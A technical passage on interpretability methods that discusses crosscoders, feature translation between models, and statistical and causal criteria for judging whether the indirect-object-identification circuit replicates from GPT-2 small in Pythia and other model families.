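A standard crosscoder is biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one. Researchers usually judge how one-sided a feature is by its relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d^A‖ / (‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖)

A value of 0.5 means that the feature's two decoder directions are equally long, and 1 means that only model A uses the feature. The 500 features most biased towards Llama in Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder averaged 0.89, so their Qwen directions were still about an eighth as long as their Llama directions. Reserved sections recovered more of the truly exclusive features in tests on artificial data with known features, but they usually produced more false ones too.

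The bias towards sharing is the more dangerous error when porting a circuit, because it can create a counterpart that the target model doesn't use. This is hard to notice because the encoder averages both models' activations, so strong evidence of a repeated name in GPT-2 could activate the shared feature even if Pythia's activations contain little sign of one.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains a shared dictionary of features on four models of about 1 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Half the time during training, all four models contribute to selecting the active features, with their contributions scaled to equal size. The other half, one randomly chosen model determines the selection alone. Training also requires each model's features to help rebuild the other models' activations.

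| Dictionary | Variance explained, average of four models | Variance explained, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 83% | 87% |
| SharedSAE, one model selecting | 80% | 82% |
| Standard crosscoder | 57% | 23% |

When each model selected features on its own, the correlation between feature strengths across models was 1.8 times as high as for SAEs trained separately and matched afterwards. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement comes directly from the training objective. This method is still a better basis for porting a circuit than a standard crosscoder, because a researcher can check whether a feature is active by running only the target model.

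A crosscoder can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two causes when they compared a base model with its chat version. In complete shrinkage, an L1 penalty pushes one model's decoder direction to zero even though the feature would help reconstruct that model's activations. In latent decoupling, both models represent the concept, but the crosscoder uses different features for each. Some "chat-only" and "base-only" features pointed in exactly the same direction. Training the crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty largely avoided both problems.

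If this happened with GPT-2 and Pythia, the dictionary might contain a separate repeated-name feature for each model, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that Pythia lacks the signal. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, trains a "null" crosscoder as a control and requires the real one to find at least twice as many exclusive features. A similar control for two language models could train a crosscoder on one model and a rotated copy of itself, so that any exclusive feature would be false.

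Crosscoder dictionaries also vary between training runs, as ordinary SAEs do. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party feature with all three seeds but the American exceptionalism feature with only two, so one run is not enough to conclude that a feature is absent. With smaller reserved sections, they found both features but missed some of the more specific political ones.

### Turning a translated feature into a circuit test

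Two models can share a feature but compute it differently. For example, a feature for "John is repeated" could come from duplicate token heads in one model and induction heads in another. The feature's decoder direction in the dictionary would look the same either way.

Wang, Ge and colleagues found a case in which two models have similar features but compute differently. Besides matching features, they used path patching to study how Mamba continues a repeated sequence such as "A B … A". A transformer's previous token head records A at the position of B. In Mamba, the convolution in layer 17 combines A and B and writes them into the model's memory at the token after B. They call the two mechanisms the same algorithm, but a test that patched Mamba's memory only at the position of B would miss Mamba's version.

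To connect a feature to a circuit, a researcher has to intervene on the feature in the target model and check the effect on the component that should use it. Chen and colleagues did this with a feature in GPT-2 small that switches an attention head off by sending its attention to the first token. They translated the feature to GPT-2 medium and removed its contribution from the input to later heads. For at least one head, attention to the first token fell, as predicted, but the feature had the opposite effect on attention elsewhere in the model. Because 224 heads come after the point where the translated feature enters, one could respond as predicted by chance. Repeating the search with random directions would show how often this happens.

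For IOI, the circuit hypothesis already names the reader, which makes the test stricter. Suppose a researcher has translated the repeated-name signal from GPT-2 small to Pythia. They can remove it at the final word with

x′ = x − (s − s̄) d

Here d is the translated decoder direction, s is the feature's strength on this prompt, and s̄ is its average strength on prompts with three unrelated names. Patching the feature instead means replacing s̄ with the feature's strength on a counterfactual prompt. Making the change only in the input to the name movers' queries tests the connection itself. The name movers should then attend more to the first "John", and the logit difference should fall.

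Pythia's copy suppression heads don't use the S-inhibition signal, so removing the feature from their input should change their output little. If the removal affects them as strongly as it affects the name movers, the direction probably carries something more general than that signal.

The researcher should run the same test in GPT-2 small first, because if the feature carries only the name and not the stronger position signal, removing it should have a modest effect even in a model with the same circuit.

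*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers a good set of controls. It fits a rotation between two models on one set of concepts, then steers the target model with translated vectors for held-out concepts. It compares the effects of these vectors with those of the target's own vectors, random directions and vectors translated by a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs. A similar test for IOI would fit the map on ordinary text or one set of names and test it on other names. If a map fitted on shuffled pairs worked as well as the real one, the effect would come from disturbing the name mover heads, not from the translated signal.

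### Comparing models with a common yardstick

Some quantities have the same definition in every model, so researchers can compare how models represent them without a learned dictionary or a map.

#### Counting characters in a line

Anthropic found that one of its models tracks how many characters have passed since the last line break, which helps it predict the next line break. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for this in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters. Tokenizers often merge line breaks with other characters, so they counted any token containing a line break as a line break. They trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the character count.

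| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe's R² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.79 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% across sizes | 0.49 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |

R² is the share of the variation in character count that the probe explains. In four of the five families, the count is easy to read from at least one model. GPT-2 is the exception, but it also fails the behaviour check. T-Tech suggests that the training data explains this failure. Model size doesn't explain it, because GPT-2 XL was right far less often than the much smaller Pythia-410M.

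Probe quality doesn't track how well the model does the task. Pythia-160M has a slightly better probe than Pythia-410M but predicts barely half as many line breaks. Gemma 3 4B has a poor probe, although every Gemma 3 model tested was right at least 64% of the time. The probes show that the information is present, but they don't show that the model uses it. A causal test would remove the counting directions and check whether the probability of a line break falls.

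The study also plotted the average activation at each count and found smooth, helix-like curves. It treats their direction, anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen and clockwise in Gemma 2 and GPT-2, as a difference between models. But the plots use principal components, whose signs are arbitrary. Flipping one axis reverses the direction, so only the shape and order of the points can be compared between models.

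#### Code concepts in Qwen and DeepSeek

Programming languages offer another way to compare models, because their grammar fixes the list of concepts in advance. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. For each concept, such as a "for" loop, he wrote prompts that used it in many ways and kept the MLP neurons that were active in all of them. He did the same for prompts where the keyword appeared outside its role, such as in a comment. The concept fraction is the share of the first set of neurons that isn't in the second.

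The two models had broadly similar rankings of concepts by number of dedicated neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the concept fraction peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. A researcher who converted Qwen's layer 19 to the same relative depth in DeepSeek would look at about layer 22, some 15 layers past the peak.

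Some of that gap could come from the measurement. Wilam counted a neuron in either model as active if its value exceeded 0.5, although the scale of activations can differ between models and layers. Nearly every neuron in Qwen's late layers passed this threshold. Linear probes could also distinguish the concepts from the bare keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the peak in this measure isn't the only place where the model represents the concept.

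Wilam tested the neurons' effects only in Qwen and only for Python. Removing a concept's own neurons had a clearly more specific effect than removing random ones for four concepts, including "import" and "while". The results were marginal for two others, and "break" failed the test. The same experiment would be harder in DeepSeek, where the sets of neurons grow gradually over the layers and leave no obvious layer to ablate.

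## Deciding whether the circuit has replicated

Testing a circuit in another model family produces several kinds of evidence, which can conflict. For example, the target model may have heads that look like name movers, yet it may do the task just as well without them. Whether that counts as a replication depends on whether the claim is about the behaviour, the types of head, their connections or the whole algorithm.

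### Six criteria, from weakest to strongest

| What the target model shares with the source | Test | Null comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | Preference rate and logit difference on matched prompts | Guessing, which gives a preference rate of 50% |
| Heads with the same signature | Attention and copying scores | The best scores of any head after shuffling which name counts as the answer |
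| The effect of removal | Ablate all the heads in a role together | The same number of random heads from the same layers |
| The connections | Path patching from one role to the next | Random senders from the same layers |
| A faithful circuit made only of the predicted roles | Ablate all other heads | Random circuits of the same size |
| The response to changes in the algorithm's variables | Interchange interventions (explained below) | The same interventions on random heads, and the predictions of a rival algorithm |

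Each test in the table rules out alternatives that the ones above it leave open. A head can attend to "Mary" without affecting the answer, and removing a head can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to its supposed role. But a model can fail one test and still pass a test below it. Mamba, for example, has no attention heads and so can't match an attention signature, but it could still respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts.

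For a replication, the researcher should build the faithful circuit in the fifth row only from heads that have passed the tests for their roles, and treat the MLP blocks as in the original study. A circuit from automated discovery does not qualify, because EAP-IG keeps whichever connections help, so a circuit with 80% faithfulness may rely on heads outside the hypothesis.

It also makes sense to run every test on the source model first. If GPT-2 small fails a test of its own circuit, Pythia failing the same test isn't evidence against replication.

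### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. Each is faithful, but neither is the full explanation. They therefore also require completeness. For every set of heads K within the circuit C, the following gap should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

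Here M is the full model and F is the average logit difference.

Suppose a target model scores 4.0 and can detect the repeated name through either duplicate token heads or induction heads. A circuit with only the duplicate token heads scores 3.8, so it looks 95% faithful. If we remove those heads from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit drops to 0 while the model still scores 3.7, which shows that the circuit left out the induction heads.

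The 26 heads in the IOI circuit can form about 67 million sets, too many to test each one. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that built up a set one head at a time to widen the gap. Only the greedy search found large gaps, of up to 3.09, and most of its sets mixed several classes and had no clear interpretation. A gap of similar relative size in Pythia would therefore show that the explanation is incomplete, but not that Pythia differs from GPT-2 small.

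Minimality asks whether every head belongs in the circuit. For each head v, there should be some set K for which this difference is large:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The set K accounts for redundancy, since a name mover with a working backup can seem useless until K includes the backup. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, or about 0.04. That threshold is low, so anyone porting the circuit should report each head's score, not just whether it passed.

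### Testing a circuit against chance

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns similar criteria into statistical tests. Three are strict, and two compare the circuit with random circuits.

| Test | What a circuit must do to pass | IOI circuit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the full model on about half of the prompts (40% to 60%) | Fails |
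| Independence | Leave behind a model whose scores are unrelated to the full model's | Fails |
| Minimality | Contain no edge that matters as little as a randomly added one | Fails |
| Sufficiency | Be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits | Passes |
| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than at least 90% of random circuits | Passes |

The last two tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. To pass at the 5% significance level, the circuit being tested has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% as many edges as the full model.

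Only two circuits passed all three strict tests, and both came from models whose programs had been written directly into the weights. The original IOI circuit was not one of them, so an IOI circuit that fails the strict tests in a target model has done no worse than the original. Passing the tests against random circuits is a more reasonable requirement for a circuit being tested in a new model.

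The two definitions of minimality also lead to different results. Wang and colleagues test each head after removing a chosen set of other heads, while Shi and colleagues remove each edge from the otherwise intact circuit. Edges from backup heads can matter in Wang's test but have almost no effect in Shi's. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little effect on its faithfulness.

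Passing a strict test isn't always strong evidence either. The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that the circuit matches the model, so with few enough prompts almost any circuit passes. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their strict tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 3 higher than the model on half of the prompts and 3 lower on the rest would pass.

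The damage caused by removing a circuit can also be misleading. With counterfactual ablation, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, so Shi and colleagues conclude that this measure isn't enough to judge a circuit. They still defend circuit analysis in a modest form, because the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

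The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness depends partly on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to insert in their place
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it
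- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. They then varied the method for the IOI circuit.

| Change to the original method | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Insert activity from a single three-name sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
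| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below zero. Ablating edges at specific positions matches the original hypothesis best, but its median score was well over 100%.

The last row of the table is only a matter of arithmetic. If the full model scores 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0, dividing the circuit's total by the full model's gives 4.0/4.5, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 138%.

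Miller and colleagues also found that faithfulness varied widely between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average, because a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

In their view, the ablation helps define the task, so they don't conclude that circuits are meaningless. Mean ablation over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also work out that a name is needed.

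They demonstrated this in a tiny transformer with a known program. One of its edges carried only the positions of tokens, which are the same in the original and counterfactual prompts. That edge was therefore necessary under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation. Three discovery algorithms seemed to make mistakes when the researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by counterfactual ablation.

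One faithfulness score isn't enough to claim replication, even if it is the same in both models. The researcher should repeat the measurement with several reasonable methods, using each on both models. If the target circuit is clearly more faithful than random circuits under all of them, the result doesn't depend on which of these methods is used. If it is more faithful only under edge ablation, the researcher should state that when claiming replication.

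### Changing the algorithm's variables

The most demanding criterion comes from causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must affect the network's answer in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's answer.

An interchange intervention tests this. The researcher runs the model on one prompt but replaces the chosen part's activity with its activity on a second prompt, the donor. They make the same substitution in the algorithm and check whether the model and the algorithm give the same answer. Interchange accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the answers match.

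Mueller and colleagues model IOI with two variables, the position of the repeated name and its identity. They look for both in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, trying every subset of the four heads. The model builds on a formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to GPT-2 small:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 if it matches the original prompt and −1 if it is reversed. For an original prompt with the names Mary, John and John, the possible donors give these predictions:

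| Names in the donor prompt | Position | Name | Predicted logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | 1 | 1 | 3.30 |
| John, Mary, Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | −1 | 1 | −1.32 |
| Mary, John, Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.30 |

In the third row, which is the most revealing, "John" is still the repeated name, but its first mention has moved to where "Mary" was. If the name movers rely mainly on position, they should now copy "John" instead of "Mary", even though neither prompt supports "John" as the answer.

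A target model doesn't need the same two coefficients. A researcher can estimate them from two of the rows and predict the others. If the third row stays as high as the first, the model uses only the name's identity and still discards the repeated name, but without the position signal that GPT-2 small relies on. The researcher has to specify in the circuit hypothesis, in advance, whether that counts as the same algorithm.

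### More than one explanation can fit

More than one explanation may fit even when a circuit scores perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in 536 ways.

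Starting from the algorithm didn't identify a single explanation. Two algorithms for computing XOR could be mapped onto the network in a total of 159 ways with perfect interchange accuracy, and each algorithm had at least one such mapping. With five neurons per layer instead of two, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Even if a careful search finds that the GPT-2 algorithm fits Pythia, Pythia may not use that algorithm, because an equally careful search might have found that another one fits too. A researcher should therefore name a rival algorithm in advance and choose an intervention for which the two predict different results. One rival for IOI is that late heads lower the logit of "John" directly instead of steering the name movers. Both accounts predict that the model will answer correctly, but only the steering account predicts that path patching will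 shift the name movers' attention.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. With such a mapping, high interchange accuracy is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm, because the mapping itself can perform the computation.

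The usual answer is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can store variables non-linearly, but that nobody had found a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained language model. The restriction is therefore reasonable when testing a circuit in another model, though it may be wrong. Replacing the whole outputs of specific attention heads, as in the IOI example, is safest because it needs no fitted mapping. A researcher who fits a mapping should test it on new names and repeat the procedure on a copy of the target model with random weights.

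Méloux and colleagues discuss several other replies. A pragmatic one is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Another is that an explanation is more trustworthy if it passes many different tests than if it scores perfectly on one. They also accept that tiny networks differ greatly from language models. The number of explanations fell when they trained a network on up to four tasks at once, and language models learn far more tasks than that. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, so they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

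A port has an advantage over their experiments because its hypothesis comes from another model, so the researcher can't pick whichever of many explanations happens to fit the target model. Researchers lose this advantage if they adjust the roles after seeing the results.

### The dispute over IOI in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues found the GPT-2 algorithm, including name movers, in Pythia models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu found that removing five Pythia 1B heads that looked like name movers raised accuracy by 7 points. The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

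| | Tigges and colleagues | *Pattern Selectivity* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia 160M to 2.8B | Pythia 1B |
| Prompts | 70, from Wang and colleagues' generator | 500, from one template |
| How they chose name movers | Effect on the logit difference, and a copying score above 10% | The five highest ratios of attention to "Mary" over "John" |
| Intervention | Path patching | Mean ablation over ordinary IOI prompts |
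| Effect measured | Direct | Total |
| Main metric | Logit difference | Accuracy |
| Random controls | None reported | Ten sets of heads |

The 7-point rise is weak evidence that the heads do harm. It is only about one standard deviation above the average for random heads, and it comes almost entirely from names overtaking other words, not from a better choice between the two names. But anyone who claims that name movers are important still has to explain the rise.

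#### Three ways both results could be right

**Other heads may compensate.** A head's direct effect is what it contributes to the logits itself. To measure it, *Successor Heads* (2023) swaps the head's output for an ablated one only at the end of the model, so no later part can respond. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, and this includes those responses:

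total effect = direct effect + response of later parts

If removing the name movers directly lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and backup heads add 1.9, the total effect is only −0.1. This is roughly what happens in GPT-2 small, where removing all the name movers lowers the logit difference by 5%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation in Pythia 1B on ordinary text and found partial compensation for many heads in the later layers.

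**Pythia may rely more on suppressing "John" than on copying "Mary".** Tigges and colleagues give only a combined figure, over 70%, for the direct effect of name movers and copy suppression heads. Copy suppression heads in Pythia lower the logit of "John", so an attention test could label them as subject-attending heads. Removing that group lowered Pythia 1B's score by 33 points.

The order of the layers fits this explanation. Of Xu's five subject-attending heads, head 12.1 attends most strongly to "John". Four of the five name mover candidates are in layers 10 and 11, so 12.1 runs too late to steer them. It could steer the fifth, 13.1, or lower the logit of "John" directly.

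**The two studies may have tested different heads.** Xu didn't check whether the candidate heads copy the names they attend to, and the top candidate, head 13.1, attends mainly to the first token in a general test. But Tigges and colleagues' cutoff for copying was only 10%, which might let in fairly ordinary heads. In GPT-2 small, name movers scored above 95% and the average head below 20%.

Xu suggests instead that the previous token heads have already determined the answer before the late heads attend to "Mary". This is hard to reconcile with the combined ablation. If the answer were already determined, removing the name movers and subject-attending heads together shouldn't have made the model slightly prefer "John".

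The early and late heads look more like two stages of one circuit, as in GPT-2 small, than like the partly redundant routes Xu describes. If the routes were redundant, removing either group should do little damage, but removing the early heads lowered performance by 82 points and removing the late heads lowered it by 53. The induction heads should connect the two stages, yet removing them lowered performance by only 1 point, possibly because Xu's mean ablation preserved their signal that a name was repeated.

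#### The experiment that would decide it

The experiment should use Pythia 1B and one shared set of prompts, measure effects by the logit difference, and use counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names. The researcher would choose one set of name movers by each study's rules, then measure the direct and total effects of each set and of at least 19 matched random sets of heads. Repeating this in GPT-2 small would check the method, since its name movers should have a large direct effect and a small total effect.

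| Direct effect of the candidates in Pythia 1B | Total effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Large for both sets | Small | Other parts compensate, and both studies are right |
| Large for both sets | Large | Xu's metric, prompts or ablation hid the effect |
| Large only for the set with copying scores | Either | Xu's attention test chose the wrong heads |
| Small for both sets | Small | Pythia 1B does the task mainly without name movers |

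In the last case, the researcher should test the copy suppression heads in the same way. If they had a large direct effect, Pythia 1B would still be discarding the repeated name, but mostly by suppressing it instead of copying the other name.

### A graded verdict

Researchers have no agreed standard for declaring that a circuit has replicated. The scale below combines the tests in this section, and others might reasonably set its boundaries differently.

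| Verdict | Evidence required | Example for IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | All the predicted roles and connections beat their controls, a circuit of only those roles is about as faithful as in the source model, and interchange interventions have the predicted effects | A Llama model passes every test that GPT-2 small passes |
| Replicated in part | At least one role and one of its connections pass, but others fail or remain untested | S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, but no induction heads detect the repetition |
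| Same algorithm by other parts | Interchange interventions have the predicted effects, but different kinds of parts do the work | Mamba discards the repeated name without attention heads |
| Not replicated | The model does the task, but the algorithm's predictions fail in tests that worked in the source model | Changing which name is repeated affects the answer only through a mechanism that the hypothesis rules out |
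| Untestable | The model fails the task, the prompts can't be aligned, or the tests don't work even in the source model | The target prefers the right name on only half of the prompts |

A lack of positive results counts as "not replicated" only if the experiment could have detected an effect as large as the one in GPT-2 small, allowing for roles that many heads share. Otherwise, replication is untestable with the methods used.

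By this scale, the IOI circuit has partly replicated in Pythia. The models do the task, and path patching supports three of the circuit's connections. But copy suppression heads help in Pythia and hurt in GPT-2 small, and it is still unclear how important name movers are in Pythia 1B. Neither study tested the connection from previous token heads to induction heads, or a circuit made only of the predicted roles.

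### What to report

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that researchers seldom report uncertainty or stability for the circuits they find. This matters because a circuit reflects the prompts and the method as well as the model. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), paraphrasing the prompts is enough to change EAP-IG circuits markedly. A report on a port should therefore include:

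- **The prediction.** The roles, connections, thresholds and rival algorithm, as written down before the tests on the target model.
- **The setup.** The exact checkpoints, the software settings and one prompt as a list of tokens.
- **The behaviour.** The preference rate, logit difference and accuracy for each template.
- **The choice of heads.** The selection rule, and the scores of every head, including those that narrowly missed the cutoff.
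- **The ablation.** All six of Miller and colleagues' choices, and the results of at least one reasonable alternative.
- **The effects.** Direct and total effects separately, with the number of random controls and their spread.
- **The source model's results.** The same tests on the source model, side by side with the target's.
- **The variation.** Faithfulness across individual prompts, and the changes that come from new samples, paraphrases and training seeds.
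- **The gaps.** Every test that the researchers didn't run, and a separate verdict for each role.

If an AI agent labels the heads, the report should also state whether the agent knew the published circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit from the literature and correctly names heads 5.8 and 6.9 as induction heads. An agent that knows the circuit may assign the expected roles without finding them in the data, so it is safer to hide the task and the head numbers from the agent during labeling.

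## Finding out why a replication failed

If GPT-2 small passes every test of the IOI circuit and a Pythia model fails one, Pythia may do the task differently, but a bug, an unlucky choice of prompts or backup heads could also cause the failure. Those explanations are easier to check than a new mechanism, so researchers should rule them out first.

### The order of checks

The table starts with the cheapest checks. A failure at one row makes the results of later rows hard to interpret.

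| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The source model fails too | A bug, a wrong checkpoint or a changed setting | Reproduce the published result in the source model with the ported code |
| The source passes, but the target's scores are constant or near zero | The software or prompts don't suit the target, for example because its tokenizer groups digits differently | Use the same code to find a simple mechanism in the target, such as induction heads |
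| The result changes with the wording or the order of the names | The circuit depends on the prompt | Run both models on the same range of templates and measure the variation within each |
| The two models' circuits have different connections | Noise in circuit discovery | Repeat the discovery on new samples of prompts, and test each circuit on the other samples |
| The circuit far outperforms the full model | The ablation cuts off information that the full model uses | Restore the connections from one word at a time |
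| Only one method or metric shows the failure | The methods measure different things | Repeat the test in both models with a second method and metric |
| Removing the predicted heads changes little | Backup heads, a role spread over many heads, or candidates that are really attention sinks | Measure direct effects, then ablate larger groups |
| The failure survives every check above | A different mechanism | Test a rival circuit in both models |

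The first check would have flagged the 57% preference rate for "GPT-2 124M", which is far below the published figure for GPT-2 small.

Code that works on the source model can fail on the target. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried the original ACDC code on Pythia models, but its metric collapsed, so they switched to another library. Without the second check, a researcher could mistake such a software failure for a missing circuit.

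### How much circuits vary inside one model

A replication in another model family usually compares one circuit from each model. The comparison is informative only if circuits vary less within a model than between models, but several studies suggest that they vary a lot within a single model.

#### Same heads, extra connections

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the published IOI circuit on prompts where it should fail. Before the final sentence, they added either "Mary was happy", so that both names occurred twice, or two such sentences, so that "Mary" occurred three times. An algorithm that discards repeated names would then have no right answer to output. They used 200 prompts of each type.

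| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

All three rows come from GPT-2 small. If the last had come from Pythia instead, most readers would compare it with the first and conclude that the two families work differently.

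Nainani and colleagues traced the high scores to the ablation. On ordinary prompts, the second "John" is the only word whose path through the duplicate token heads matters, so the published circuit leaves out the paths from other words. When "Mary" is repeated too, the full model also sends a signal about "Mary" to the S-inhibition heads, and head 8.6 splits its attention about evenly between the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, the ablation removes the signal about "Mary", so head 8.6 attends mostly to "John", the name the circuit is supposed to discard.

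They then repeated the path patching search on the new prompts. The resulting circuits used the same 26 heads, with 120 and 130 connections instead of 110, so 92% and 85% of their connections were also in the original. Faithfulness fell to 0.77 and 0.79. The search method partly explains why all the heads were reused, because they started from the published circuit and added to it. But they also measured the effect of every head in the model, and no new name movers or S-inhibition heads stood out.

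An automated method makes nearly the same change of prompt appear to affect the circuit much more. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* includes IOI prompts with a filler sentence, such as "Mary was talking on the phone". In GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits for ordinary and filler prompts had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.52 to 0.57. Yet on filler prompts, the circuit found on ordinary prompts scored 0.61, slightly better than the circuit found on filler prompts, which scored 0.56.

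#### Same heads, different signals

A model can also use the same head for different reasons on two prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (February 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt. The method starts from the heads that affect the answer directly. To explain why each head attends where it does, it splits the head's query-key matrix into separate directions and finds which earlier parts of the model write along those directions strongly enough to sustain that attention. It repeats this for each earlier head it finds.

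The researchers applied the method to IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, keeping only the prompts the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of connections and directions, and grouped the circuits by how much these sets overlapped.

GPT-2 small had two clear groups, one for prompts that begin "Mary and John" and one for prompts that begin "John and Mary". The answer was "Mary" in both. Wording made no clear difference within either group. Pythia-160M had many smaller groups, which were divided by wording rather than by name order.

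Name mover 9.9 appeared in both GPT-2 groups but received very different signals. When the right name came second, four heads added a signal to it that was labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 used that signal to find the name. When the right name came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the study's interpretability test, so the difference between the signals is better established than their meaning.

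Nainani and colleagues also found that when both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small did better if the correct name came first. They link this to previous token head 2.2, which responds mainly to whichever name came first.

The prompts for both models therefore have to use the same name order. If the GPT-2 prompts all began "Mary and John" and the Pythia prompts all began "John and Mary", the name movers could receive different signals even if both models worked the same way. Testing Pythia with a single prompt wording is also risky. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* used one IOI template, so some of its results for Pythia 1B may apply only to that template.

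Different signals don't prove that the circuits are incompatible. The February study didn't test whether a circuit from one group of prompts works on the other group.

#### Different connections, same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran that kind of test on a copying task in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, so the model had to supply the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, with new words each time, and got 75 circuits.

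Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. This gap was statistically reliable in every model, which at first suggested that the circuits specialised. But repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs.

These differences hardly affected what the circuits could do. On words from another run in the same band, a circuit was 99% to 102% as accurate as on its own words. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. When the researchers replaced the activations at the final position with those from a prompt in another band, the model gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. They call the pattern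 "phantom specialization". When several connections can do the same job, small differences between samples determine which ones ACDC keeps.

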